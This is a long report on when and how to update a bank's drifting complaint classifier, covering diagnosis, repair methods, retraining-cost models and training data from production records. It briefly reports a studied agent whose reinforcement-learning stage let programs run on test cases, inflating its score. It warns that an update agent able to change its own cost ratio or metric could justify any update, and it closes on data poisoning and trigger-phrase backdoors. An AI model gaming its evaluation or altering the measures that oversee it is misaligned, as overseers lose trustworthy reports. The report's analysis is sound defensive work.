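At 5% corruption, H-LLM reached 0.90, while the retraining methods reached 0.69 to 0.70. A fourth method, which combined old and new models, scored the same as retraining on the latest batch. H-LLM did better because it deleted corrupted records before retraining. This advantage had disappeared by 50% corruption, probably because few clean records were left. If errors fall independently in the three columns, 88% of records contain at least one error at that level, compared with 14% at 5% corruption.

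Retraining did much better than doing nothing in this experiment (0.69 against 0.44 at 5% corruption) because the link between the measurements and the disease had changed. The experiment supports cleaning the data before retraining, but it does not show that retraining did harm.

In another experiment on five public datasets (flights, poker hands, weather, electricity and forest cover), Rauba and colleagues delayed the labels and multiplied some of the test inputs by a constant. Retraining barely helped because the relationship the model had learned was still correct. H-LLM detected the corruption and reversed it. In one of the two settings, it beat the next best method by 0.02 on flights and by 0.21 on both poker hands and forest cover.

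An ablation measured each component's contribution by removing one at a time. Accuracy was 76% with the full system, 52% without self-healing, and also 52% when only diagnosis was removed. Without testing, the system used GPT-4's first suggestion and reached 62%. Testing therefore added 14 of the 24 percentage points, compared with 10 from GPT-4's first suggestion alone.

These results have three weaknesses. First, the corruption suited the method. Deleting corrupted data was the best repair in every run of the main experiment, so the results don't show whether H-LLM can choose correctly between, say, a data fault and a new filing rule. Second, none of the competing methods cleaned its data. Third, the study does not compare H-LLM with a fixed rule. One that rejected negative insulin values and ages above 120 might have achieved much of the same gain without an LLM.

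The gains were also smaller against stronger methods. In a wider comparison on the diabetes task, H-LLM scored 0.76, against 0.70 for a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree designed for data streams. On the weather data, it raised the accuracy of XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, from 0.67 to 0.71. The paper's text puts the smallest gain for any type of model at 11 points, but its table shows this four-point gain.

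The third weakness is the test window. It works when a change is sudden and labels arrive quickly, but the bank waits weeks for its labels. The labels also have to be right. In the week of the faulty screen, the test would choose a useless candidate that always answered "account opening" over the sound old model, because the candidate would agree with about 81% of the recorded labels and the old model with only about 20%. The H-LLM experiments avoided this problem because they corrupted the inputs but not the labels. The bank would need a test set that people had labeled without using the faulty screen.

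### Later work on diagnosis

Nobody seems to have independently replicated H-LLM. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, supports the general idea and compares using one fix for every failure to treating a patient without a diagnosis. However, it overstates the evidence by describing H-LLM's evaluations as covering healthcare and finance, when the patients were simulated and the other data were the five public datasets above.

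*AIVV* (2026) describes a related design for autonomous systems. A group of LLMs first decides whether an alarm reflects a real fault or a nuisance. If it is a nuisance, another LLM, the "inspector", decides whether to recalibrate the alarm's limit, fine-tune the prediction model, or try both. A separate LLM, the "tuner", applies that decision to a copy of the model. The copy replaces the original only if it no longer triggers the alarm.

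Working on a copy is a sensible precaution, because a bad repair leaves the deployed model untouched. The test is less convincing because it uses the updated limit, so a copy whose predictions were no better could pass if the limit had become looser. A bank that adopted this design should prevent the agent that chooses the repair from also changing the limit.

### Six repairs

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of changing a trained model. A much shorter list is enough for the bank, and half of the options on it do not change the model's weights.

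Fixing the data feed is the right repair for the faulty screen. The bank corrects the bug, finds out when it began, and removes or relabels the affected cases. It should keep the original records in case the correction turns out to be wrong. No training is necessary unless an earlier update used the bad labels.

If the classifier is an LLM, the bank can also change its prompt. When scam payments move from "fraud" to "payments", adding a sentence to the prompt's definitions may be enough. This needs no training data, though the bank still needs checked complaints to test the result. With a conventional classifier, engineers could add a rule after the model that moves certain "fraud" predictions to "payments". Neither repair changes the weights, so neither can cause forgetting, but other answers may still change. For example, a long instruction about scams might lead an LLM to classify ordinary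 card disputes as scams. Afdideh and colleagues point out that a prompt the organisation maintains is a lasting part of the system, so the bank should record each version, as it would for a new model.

The next three repairs change the weights, which risks catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. If old kinds of complaint are missing from those examples, nothing stops the adjustments from making the model worse at them.

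For example, a simple classifier might score each type of complaint and pick the type with the highest score. A complaint about a mortgage fee scores 2.0 for "mortgage fees" and 1.0 for "payments", so the classifier labels it correctly. The bank then fine-tunes the model on 300 scam complaints, all labelled "payments". Fine-tuning can easily reduce the error on these by raising the "payments" score for every text. If that score rises by 1.5, the mortgage complaint scores 2.5 for "payments", and the classifier mislabels it. The training set contained no mortgage complaints, so the training error does not include this mistake.

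The usual protection is replay data, old examples mixed in with the new:

total error = error on new examples + λ × error on replay data

A larger λ protects old skills better but slows the learning of new ones. The labels in the replay data must also follow the current rules, so the bank has to relabel any old scam complaints in that data.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model through a small add-on called an adapter. It freezes each original table of weights, W, and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

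new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so training adjusts only the 262,000 or so numbers in B and A, about 1.6% as many. Afdideh and colleagues estimate that training an adapter takes tens to hundreds of labeled examples, compared with thousands to millions for fine-tuning all the weights.

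An adapter has less room to overwrite old skills, but it still can, because it affects how the model handles every complaint while it is switched on. Its main advantage is that the bank can remove it and get exactly the old model back. If engineers merge the adapter into the weights to save computing time, they need a saved copy of the original weights to undo the change.

Fine-tuning all the weights makes sense when the change is too broad for an adapter and the bank has plenty of good new examples. The risk of forgetting is higher, and rollback requires a complete copy of the old model.

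Retraining from the base model suits a classifier that has accumulated many changes, or one whose old labels follow outdated rules. The bank first has to correct the whole dataset. Training on old and new cases together reduces the risk of forgetting, except for types of case whose records the bank has deleted. But any of the model's answers may change, so it needs the broadest testing. For an LLM, this is usually the most expensive repair. A small conventional classifier may retrain in minutes, and most of the work is then preparing the data and testing the result.

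The bank can also withdraw the model and let caseworkers sort complaints by hand, which makes sense when mistakes do serious harm and no tested repair is ready. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends that organisations decide beforehand who is accountable for finding the cause of a failure and who needs to know when a model goes offline. It also warns that organisations have limited insight into LLMs they rent from a vendor. A bank that rents its model may be unable to change the weights, so its only options would be to change the data feed or the prompt, or to withdraw the model.

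| Repair | Cause it suits | Data needed | Cost | Risk of forgetting | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the data feed | Faulty form, sensor or label record | Evidence of when the fault began; corrected records | Mostly engineers' time | None | Easy if the original records survive |
| Change the prompt or surrounding code | New rule that people can state in words | Checked cases for testing only | Low | None in the weights, though other answers may change | Easy: restore the old version |
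| Fine-tune with an adapter | Narrow change in wording or subject | Tens to hundreds of labeled cases, plus replay data | Moderate | Moderate | Easy if the adapter stays separate |
| Fine-tune all weights | Broad change that leaves old labels valid | Thousands of labeled cases or more, plus replay data | High for an LLM | High without replay data | Needs a full copy of the old model |
| Retrain from the base model | Many changes, or outdated labels throughout the records | Full, corrected dataset | Usually highest for an LLM | Low for types still in the data | Needs a full copy of the old model |
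| Withdraw the model | Serious harm with no tested repair ready | Enough evidence to justify stopping | Staff time and slower service | None | Easy: switch the model back on |

The costs and risks in the table are rough judgements. Afdideh and colleagues compare the technical properties of the methods but do not measure their performance, so their survey does not show how much an adapter would forget compared with full fine-tuning on the bank's data.

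### Changing the code or the weights

Some agents can already choose between changing the code around a model and changing the model's weights. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve another model, gpt-oss-120b, at a fixed task. After each attempt, the agent read the full log, then either rewrote the prompt, tools and other code or trained a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

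One of the three tasks, LawBench, resembles the bank's task. The system reads a description of a Chinese criminal case and has to pick the correct charge from 191. In the second task, it writes a fast program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures, and in the third, it reconstructs missing values in measurements of gene activity.

| Task | Start | Code changes only | Code and weight changes | Previous best |
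|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Protein calculation (microseconds; lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Gene activity (score; higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Changing the weights further improved results on all three tasks, with a very large gain on the protein calculation. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that code changes affect how a model searches and acts, while weight changes give it subject knowledge that no prompt could provide.

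The details make the distinction between changing the code and changing the weights less clear. On LawBench, the "code" changes included building a conventional text classifier based on word and character frequencies, so even this stage involved training a model. On gene activity, the gain from changing the weights came with two extra lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. The agent hadn't found those lines while editing the code, but a biologist could have added them without changing the weights.

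The LawBench score is also probably too high. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote programs that ran on the test cases, and their results determined its reward, so the final 70.1% doesn't measure accuracy on unseen cases. Hebbar and colleagues themselves warn that both kinds of change are optimized for the same fixed score, so a system can score well and still be fragile elsewhere.

For a bank deciding whether to let an agent choose, the order in which the agent made changes matters more than its scores. On every task, it started by changing code and switched to changing weights when progress stalled. A simple rule could do the same, but the study does not compare the agent with one. It also does not test changing the weights alone. No deployed model had degraded, so the agent never had to find out what had gone wrong.

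Starting with code changes is still reasonable, because people can inspect and undo them more easily. An engineer can read a changed prompt line by line, but nobody can do that with millions of changed weights. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that rewrites only its own code and reports that the gains from such changes seem to reach a limit. According to the paper, the risks would be higher if an agent also changed its own weights, and human observation alone would clearly not be enough protection. The bank's agent would change a separate classifier rather than itself, so this warning applies only partly, but it still suggests stricter permissions for training than for editing a prompt.

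### Does fine-tuning need a review that retraining does not?

The survey by Afdideh and colleagues describes each change to a model by its mechanism, goal, data, persistence, scope and the type of model. These six fields are useful for keeping records. For example, a bank could record that it trained a separate LoRA adapter (mechanism and scope) for its LLM classifier (model type) on 400 checked complaints (data) to correct errors caused by a new filing rule (goal), and that the change is permanent but was not part of a scheduled update (persistence). An entry such as "fine-tuned on recent complaints to improve performance" would leave out most of what a reviewer needs. An update agent could fill in all six fields each time it proposes a repair.

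In their survey, Afdideh and colleagues say that retraining usually aims to correct drift, and fine-tuning to specialise a model for a particular task. They group specialisation with changes to what a system can do, which may call for a review of the model's intended use, whereas corrections for drift may need an entry in the monitoring records. These categories might suggest that only fine-tuning needs that review. The distinction often fits the fine-tuning of a general-purpose LLM, as when a bank turns one into a complaint classifier and so gives it a new use.

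Afdideh and colleagues write, however, that the regulatory consequences of a change depend on the intended use, the risk and the legal route as well as the method. In one of their examples, a medical model is fine-tuned by training an adapter on recent hospital data, with the stated goal of correcting drift. They leave the decision about any particular change to manufacturers, regulators and auditors.

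Retraining may also require a fresh assessment under the EU AI Act. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives a new training set meant to counter drift as an example of a change that may require one. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the legal question for retraining is whether the provider planned for it in the first assessment.

Retraining and fine-tuning can each keep a model's task the same or change it. If the bank fine-tunes its classifier on scam complaints, the classifier still sorts complaints into the same 30 types. Retraining it to predict which customers will accept a refusal would change its purpose, even if the training code stayed the same. The bank should therefore check whether each update changes what the model does and, if it does, have someone review the model's intended use.

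### Three causes at the bank

The table applies all this to three problems with the complaint classifier. The first two are the faulty screen and the new filing rule. In the third, the bank launches instalment loans. Complaints about them belong under the existing type "loans", but customers describe these loans in words the classifier has rarely seen.

| | Faulty screen | New rule for scam payments | New instalment loans |
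|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank sees | Measured error jumps on the day of a software release, and one label suddenly dominates | Errors concentrate on "fraud" and "payments", while the texts look the same as before | New words appear, and complaints about one product end up under several types |
| How to confirm the cause | Ask people to label a sample without using the screen | Find the policy memo and compare labels from before and after its date | Read a sample of complaints that mention the product |
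| First repair | Fix the screen and correct or remove the affected labels | For an LLM, change the definitions in the prompt; for a conventional classifier, relabel old scam complaints and retrain | For an LLM, train an adapter on checked examples and replay data; for a conventional classifier, add the examples and retrain |
| Repair to avoid | Any training on the affected labels | Retraining on the old labels | Fine-tuning on the new complaints alone |
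| When to withdraw the model | Only if an earlier update used the bad labels and rollback is impossible | If wrongly sorted scam complaints could miss a legal deadline | If the errors do serious harm; otherwise send only these complaints to a person |

An LLM agent could help most with the second row of the table, by searching release notes, finding memos and picking complaints for people to read. If its evidence fits more than one cause, it should ask for a check that would distinguish between them before it starts any training. For example, labeling a few dozen complaints without using the faulty screen would quickly show whether the cause was a recording fault or a new filing rule.

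Two causes can also occur together. If the new filing rule takes effect in the same week as the faulty screen, the bank should fix the screen first, because every other repair needs reliable labels for training, testing or both.

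## Deciding whether an update is worth its cost, and when

Even when the bank knows which repair fits the problem, the repair may not be worth making yet. Retraining takes computing time, staff must check labels and test the candidate, and the new model may make new mistakes. But while the bank waits, the classifier keeps misfiling complaints. Most research on this choice involves no LLM and compares the cost of an update with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent.

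### The cost of updating and the cost of waiting

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, divide time into periods and add up two costs:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

The cost ratio, α, compares the price of one retraining with the price of mistakes:

α = cost of one retraining ÷ (cost of one mistake × predictions per period)

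If α is 0.10, one retraining costs as much as mistakes on 10% of a period's predictions. The same formula works for fine-tuning, which usually has a lower α.

Suppose the bank's classifier has an error of 0.12 in period 1, and the error rises by 0.02 each period for six periods. Retraining resets it to 0.10, after which it rises at the same rate. If the bank never retrains, the total is:

0.12 + 0.14 + 0.16 + 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.22 = 1.02

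If it retrains once, at the start of period 4, the total is:

0.12 + 0.14 + 0.16 + 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.14 + α = 0.78 + α

Retraining lowers the total cost if α is below 0.24. The total falls from 1.02 to 0.88 at α = 0.10, but rises to 1.08 at α = 0.30.

The bank can express this break-even point in dollars. If it handles 5,000 complaints a period and each misfiled one costs $8, a saving of 0.24 means 1,200 fewer mistakes, worth $9,600. Retraining is worthwhile if the whole job costs less than that.

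Retraining in period 3 would save the same 0.24, but retraining in period 6 would save only 0.12. Although the error is highest in period 6, the bank would have only one period left to benefit. This assumes that nothing after period 6 counts, which would be reasonable if the bank planned to replace the classifier then.

Each further retraining saves less than the one before. The table shows the total cost with the best possible timing.

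| Retrainings | Sum of errors | Total at α = 0.05 | Total at α = 0.10 | Total at α = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.56 |

The best number of retrainings is two at α = 0.05, one at α = 0.10 and none at α = 0.30, although the classifier gets worse at the same rate in every case.

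### A limit on useful retrainings

Regol and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the cheapest schedule:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α ÷ L)

T is the number of periods. L is the largest difference in error between models trained in consecutive periods and tested on the same data. In the example, T is 6, and L is 0.02 because each period of age adds 0.02 to a model's error.

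At α = 0.30 the limit is 6 − √15, or about 2.1, so the formula allows two retrainings when the best number is zero. It rules out retraining only when α is above 0.50, about twice the actual break-even point. The gap was similar on one of the paper's synthetic datasets, where the best schedule included no retraining once α reached about 0.5, but the formula guaranteed this only above 0.96.

The limit also appears to be one too low when the retraining cost is very low. At α = 0.01, the lowest-cost schedule in the example retrains in all six periods, but the formula allows only five. Replacing T with T + 1 corrects this and fits the steps of the published proof.

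Nobody knows L in advance, so Regol and colleagues used the largest difference they had observed. The formula is still a useful quick check before a team builds anything more complicated. For example, if data accumulate without shifting, L is likely to be small. Under a scaling law for language models that the paper cites, doubling the training data lowers the loss by only about 6%, so expensive retraining on slightly more of the same data will rarely be worthwhile.

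### Forecasting errors that have not happened yet

The worked example assumes that the bank knows its future errors. In practice it has to estimate them.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduced an early method for deciding when to retrain, called CARA (Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm). CARA estimates a "staleness cost" from the current model's mistakes on recent labeled data, giving more weight to mistakes on cases similar to users' current queries. In the paper's example, an estate agent uses a model to predict house prices. If studio flats have changed in price but customers ask only about mansions, retraining would bring little benefit.

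CARA has three variants. One retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the accumulated cost does, and the third at a fixed interval. For each variant, CARA tries different settings on past data and keeps the one with the lowest cost. On a dataset of Australian electricity prices, the threshold variant retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 times for the drift detector ADWIN, and its total cost was much closer to the lowest possible.

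According to the paper's abstract, CARA is more accurate than the drift detectors. But in the paper's tables, the drift detector ADWIN is slightly more accurate on electricity prices and flight delays, and much more accurate on forest cover (0.80 against 0.66 to 0.70). CARA did have a lower total cost.

Regol and colleagues point out that CARA's estimate assumes nearly stationary data, and that its settings stay fixed once it goes into use. Their own method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), forecasts the error of models that do not exist yet. It works as follows:

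1. Collect the errors of several past models on the data that came after each of them. The main experiments used seven past periods, which gave only 21 such results.
2. Fit a simple linear regression that predicts a model's error from its training date, the date of the data, the gap between the two, and how far the average inputs have recently moved.
3. Turn each prediction into a range of possible errors.
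4. Simulate the total cost over the remaining periods if the team retrains now, and again if it keeps the current model.
5. Compare the 95th percentile of the two costs, a cautious estimate of how high each could go, and choose the lower one.
6. Refit the regression when new results arrive.

The first step requires several old versions of the classifier and correct labels for each period. The bank would have some trouble with this because its newest labels are always missing. UPF could still use the older results, but it would have to forecast further ahead.

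### How well UPF did

Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real datasets and two synthetic ones, over a range of values for α. UPF had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven. Its cost was lower than the next-best method's by 18% on wildlife photographs, 8% on a synthetic dataset with concept drift, 5% on electricity prices and less than 0.5% on the other three. On the seventh dataset, flight delays, CARA's cost was about 0.5% lower than UPF's, although Regol and colleagues describe UPF in their abstract as consistently better on all seven.

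The largest saving, in the wildlife experiment, comes from only three trials, compared with ten for the other datasets. This experiment is also the closest to a large modern system. At each step the team searched among 188 pretrained vision models and fine-tuned the best one, and this work took two days on four H100 processors. A scheduling method that avoids such work when it is unnecessary could be valuable, but more trials would strengthen the evidence.

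The cautious comparison in step 5 made a small difference. On five of the six datasets where the researchers tried both, it did better than a version that used the median cost. It did slightly worse on the sixth, electricity prices.

### Why drift alarms ignore the price

The electricity results show the effect of leaving α out of a policy. The table covers eight periods, and its first row is the lowest-cost schedule, which could be known only in hindsight.

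| Policy | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA (threshold) | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0.0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |

ADWIN retrained once on average at both retraining costs, which was too often at the high cost and too rarely at the low one. This happened because a drift detector tests whether something has changed, without taking α into account. With enough data, it detects even a tiny change and triggers a retraining that costs more than it saves. Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, but they cannot know beforehand which setting suits a given α.

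Drift alarms can also fail by using up a retraining budget too early or hardly using it. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared several policies under hard limits of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, in 3,933 simulated runs. The table gives accuracy on synthetic data after the drift, for models that stay fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
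| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule clearly outperformed the error threshold and ADWIN on sudden and gradual changes. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its budget on random noise before the real change, while ADWIN used only about 30% of its budget when the change was gradual. Both did better than the schedule on recurring changes, but the differences were not statistically reliable.

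This comparison favors the schedule in one respect, because the change always came halfway through the data, when a schedule had about half its budget left. But the simulated labels arrived immediately, and Dasari expects late labels to hurt the alarm-based policies further.

The time needed to train and deploy a model also affects how often it makes sense to schedule retraining. When training and deployment together took 520 time steps, a schedule that called for retraining every 500 steps skipped every other run because the previous one was still in progress. A bank that needs six weeks to train, test and approve a candidate model can't usefully schedule a new one every month.

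When the model learned a little from every new label, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a practically significant difference, even between retraining and never retraining. The model was a simple linear one that received labels immediately, so the result may not carry over to an LLM. But it suggests that a team with a small model and labels that arrive quickly should try continuous updates before building a complicated scheduler.

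### Adding the price to an alarm

An obvious compromise is to keep the drift alarm and retrain only when the expected benefit covers the cost. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested such a rule:

retrain if (expected gain in accuracy) × (predictions that will benefit) ≥ ρ

Here ρ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of one mistake, and it equals α times the number of predictions per period. For the bank, the break-even α of 0.24 corresponds to a ρ of 1,200. This matches the number of mistakes avoided by retraining in period 4, which lowers the error rate by 0.08 for 15,000 complaints (0.08 × 15,000 = 1,200).

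It is hard to estimate how many predictions will benefit from an update. Sadeghian and colleagues based their estimate on the average gap between past alarms, and their rule sometimes blocked updates it should have allowed. With ρ at 1,000, it stopped nearly all retraining on two of the 13 data streams, and accuracy on them fell to 42.5% and 25.4%. The rule probably undervalued the updates, because an improvement can last well beyond the next alarm.

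The researchers' main proposal, a policy that can retrain, alert a person or restore the previous model, also did not perform best overall. At ρ = 1, where a retraining counts for no more than a single mistake, either a fixed schedule or retraining at every alarm gave the best result on every stream. At higher values of ρ, the new policy beat both of these and never retraining on four streams, but only within a limited range. On one of those streams, the range was from 237 to 961. Frequent retraining was better below that range, and never retraining was best above it.

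Some of these differences were smaller than the effect of choosing a better model, so better timing may not make up for an unsuitable one. With the same policy on one stream of flight data, a simple probabilistic classifier was 58.3% accurate, compared with 54.3% for the decision tree used in the main experiments.

A policy can also compare several responses to drift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a table of the expected gain from each response to each kind of drift, estimated from simulations. When only the inputs have shifted, the expected gain is 0.85 for retraining and 0.70 for adapting the model without new labels, so adaptation may be the better choice if it costs much less. When nothing has drifted, the expected gain from retraining is 0.12.

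### DARE, an agent without an LLM

Some systems learn from experience when to update a model. *AMUSE* (2024) trains a policy by reinforcement learning on simulated drift, then adapts it to real data. According to the paper, real drift may not follow the simulated pattern, so a team may have to revise its estimates and rerun the simulation.

In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli and Ji (2026) built DARE (Drift-Aware Retraining Engine), which learns from the results of its own updates. They call it an agent, but it makes decisions with a contextual bandit rather than an LLM. A contextual bandit learns which action brings the highest reward in a given situation.

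The main test used 120,000 flights in date order, in batches of 200. The underlying model predicted whether each flight would arrive more than 15 minutes late. For each batch, DARE either fine-tuned the model on it or deferred. DARE estimated the reward of each choice with a linear formula based on recent drift and performance, and added more to the estimate when the choice's results were still uncertain. The reward rose with the model's F1 score and fell with computing time. It also included a fixed penalty for each update and a small bonus for deferring when drift was low.

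| Policy | Update time (seconds) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every 10 batches | 2.29 | 0.172 | 0.509 |
| Update after three high drift scores in a row | 1.85 | 0.155 | 0.500 |
| DARE | 0.27 | 0.207 | 0.506 |

DARE spent 88.3% less time on updates than the fixed schedule and had a higher F1. It also spent 30.6% less time than a schedule that Valli and Ji matched to DARE's update rate. But it saved only about two seconds of computing over the whole run compared with updating every 10 batches. The percentage might be similar for a model that takes hours to train, but Valli and Ji did not test one.

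The model was also very weak. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of late flights and the share of punctual flights that the model identified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Every policy that updated the model stayed close to that level, with the fixed schedule scoring slightly higher than DARE. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a rule that called every flight late would have an F1 of roughly 0.30, well above DARE's 0.207.

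The table in the paper gives the policy of never updating a zero on every measure, including balanced accuracy. A balanced accuracy of zero would mean that the model got every flight wrong, whereas a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5. The zeros are therefore probably not real measurements, and without that comparison the experiment cannot show whether DARE's few updates helped at all.

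The most useful result came when Valli and Ji changed the performance measure in DARE's reward from F1 to accuracy, keeping the algorithm and data the same. The number of updates per run rose about twentyfold, from about 8 to about 169, and DARE's F1 fell from 0.229 to 0.181. Because most flights are punctual, accuracy depends mainly on them, and a model can score 82.5% without identifying any late flights.

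### What an LLM agent could add

No published study seems to have tested whether an LLM agent times updates better than a fixed schedule, a drift alarm or a method such as UPF. The case for using an agent therefore rests mostly on the information it could use.

The closest experiment is *CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025), a system for finding anomalies in streams of measurements. When a measurement falls outside the expected range, an LLM reads the values before and after it and judges whether it was a passing event or the start of a lasting change. In one example, a server's processor use jumped from about 30% to 95% and then settled at about 60%. The LLM judged this to be a lasting change, so the measurement went into the training data.

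CALM fine-tunes whenever it has collected a batch of a fixed size, so the LLM does not choose the timing. Devireddy and Huang suggest that a later version could start sooner if the LLM is accepting many measurements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.50 to 0.85 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.92 to 0.69 on another. They compared CALM only with the original model, so the experiment does not show whether using the LLM's judgments was better than fine-tuning on all the measurements. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* makes a large model responsible for triggering retraining, but its emulation records only the drift detector's alarm, so it provides no evidence about timing.

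An LLM agent's main advantage would be knowing about events that have not yet affected the data. UPF forecasts from dates, model age and recent changes in the inputs, so it cannot foresee a new complaint form, but an agent could find the announcement. Suppose the bank will introduce the form in period 5 and will have to retrain then anyway. An extra retraining in period 4 would now help for only one period and save 0.08 instead of 0.24, so at α = 0.10 it would no longer be worthwhile.

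Business context could also make an update more urgent. If the bank is about to launch a product that will double the number of loan complaints, mistakes on those complaints will soon cost more than an estimate based on past data. An agent could notice that the staff who check labels are away for two weeks, or that a slow approval would reduce the benefit. In the example, if a candidate trained in period 4 goes live only in period 5, the saving falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

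The agent should supply these facts as inputs, and ordinary code should do the calculation. The agent could propose a date for the new form, an expected number of complaints and an estimate of the gain from retraining, each with its source. A person could then check each input. If the agent only recommended waiting, a reviewer would find it harder to tell whether it had missed a cost or misread a memo.

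The bank could test such an agent on its own records before relying on it. It would replay a past year month by month and have the agent, a fixed schedule and UPF each decide using only the information available at the time. It could then compare their total costs, using the same α for all three. The bank would need the original, dated memos, because a later summary could reveal what happened next. One year gives only twelve monthly decisions, so the test would catch gross errors of judgement but could not show which of two good policies was better.

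### Who should set the cost ratio

Regol and colleagues let the practitioner set α, and Mahadevan and Mathioudakis let the system's administrator set their equivalent. Practitioners and administrators usually know what training costs, but they may know much less about the harm that mistakes cause.

Suppose retraining costs the bank $12,000. If the engineers count only the staff time needed to redirect a misfiled complaint, at $8 each, α is 0.30 and they should not retrain. If the complaints department adds missed deadlines and compensation, the cost per complaint might rise to $12. Then α is 0.20 and retraining pays. Both teams have the same classifier and forecast, but they disagree about how much harm the bank should accept to save $12,000, and more data on drift would not settle that.

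Someone responsible for the consequences of the mistakes should therefore set α, with engineers supplying the cost of training. At the bank this could be the head of complaints, who would also have to count harm to customers that never appears in the bank's accounts.

A single α also treats all mistakes alike. If the bank misfiles a scam complaint, the customer may lose the chance to recover their savings, while misfiling a question about a fee may only delay the answer. The bank can give each type of mistake its own cost before adding them up. Sadeghian and colleagues' software supports unequal costs, although their experiments used equal ones. The DARE result shows why setting these costs deserves as much attention as setting α.

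The estimate of α does not have to be exact. Regol and colleagues gave UPF and CARA wrong values of α on one dataset of game reviews, and only large errors raised the total cost by more than 1%. Overestimating α raised it more than underestimating did. However, timing mattered little on this dataset, since even ADWIN's overall cost was less than 1% above UPF's. A wrong α could do more harm where the policies differ more.

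An update agent should not be able to change α or the performance measure, because it could then justify almost any update by adjusting them. The agent can still calculate the break-even point for people who find an abstract ratio hard to judge. For a $12,000 retraining that would prevent 1,200 mistakes, it could report that the update pays for itself if each misfiled complaint costs more than $10, a figure the head of complaints can judge without knowing about α.

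## Building training data from production records

Once the bank decides to update its classifier, it needs training examples. The obvious source is its production records, which contain the complaints, the types the classifier assigned and the corrections caseworkers made. These records are recent and cost almost nothing, but nobody collected them for training. Some corrections are missing or wrong, and some labels are only the classifier's old predictions. An outsider may also have planted misleading text, and the complaints are full of customers' private details.

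### Old predictions that become labels

When a caseworker closes a case, the screen shows the type the classifier chose, and a busy caseworker may confirm it without thinking. Suppose the bank moves scam complaints from "fraud" to "payments" and then receives 1,000 of them. The classifier files all of them under "fraud", and caseworkers correct 400. The other 600 stay recorded as "fraud", so a model trained on these records learns that "fraud" is the more likely type and keeps choosing it. The records also make the classifier's error rate on these complaints appear to be 40% when it is really 100%.

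Errors that come from a model's own earlier outputs usually do more harm than random labeling mistakes. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) proves that a learner faces a fundamentally different problem when the errors are its own past answers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which training data depend on decisions that people made using the model's earlier predictions. The effects may appear only after the model has been in use for some time.

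In a small experiment in *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025), a classifier of handwritten digits learned from its own feedback for ten rounds, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 57%. In another version, the system corrected errors by looking them up in a source that tracked where its data came from, and accuracy ended at 94.6%.

Models that generate text or images have a related problem called model collapse, in which repeated training on their own output makes them lose rare cases first. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the decline can appear within a few rounds, and that mixing in synthetic data is safe only while its share stays below a limit that depends on the task. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports that this repeated training can also amplify biases already in the data. The remedy with the most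 support is keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it. *Technohybridism* (2026) credits this finding to a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

For the bank, this means keeping the human-checked complaints from earlier years in the training set, which would protect accuracy on the complaint types whose rules have not changed. Somebody has to supply new correct answers for scam payments. At the software company SAP, two people use a written codebook to check and correct the labels that a classifier gives to user comments before the company retrains the classifier (*Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback*, 2026). The training set had reached 8,757 hand-labeled comments from 40 products and services.

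### Planted records

Anyone can put text into the bank's records by filing a complaint. An attacker could use this for data poisoning, which means planting training examples that make a model misbehave. The planted examples often create a backdoor, which is bad behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

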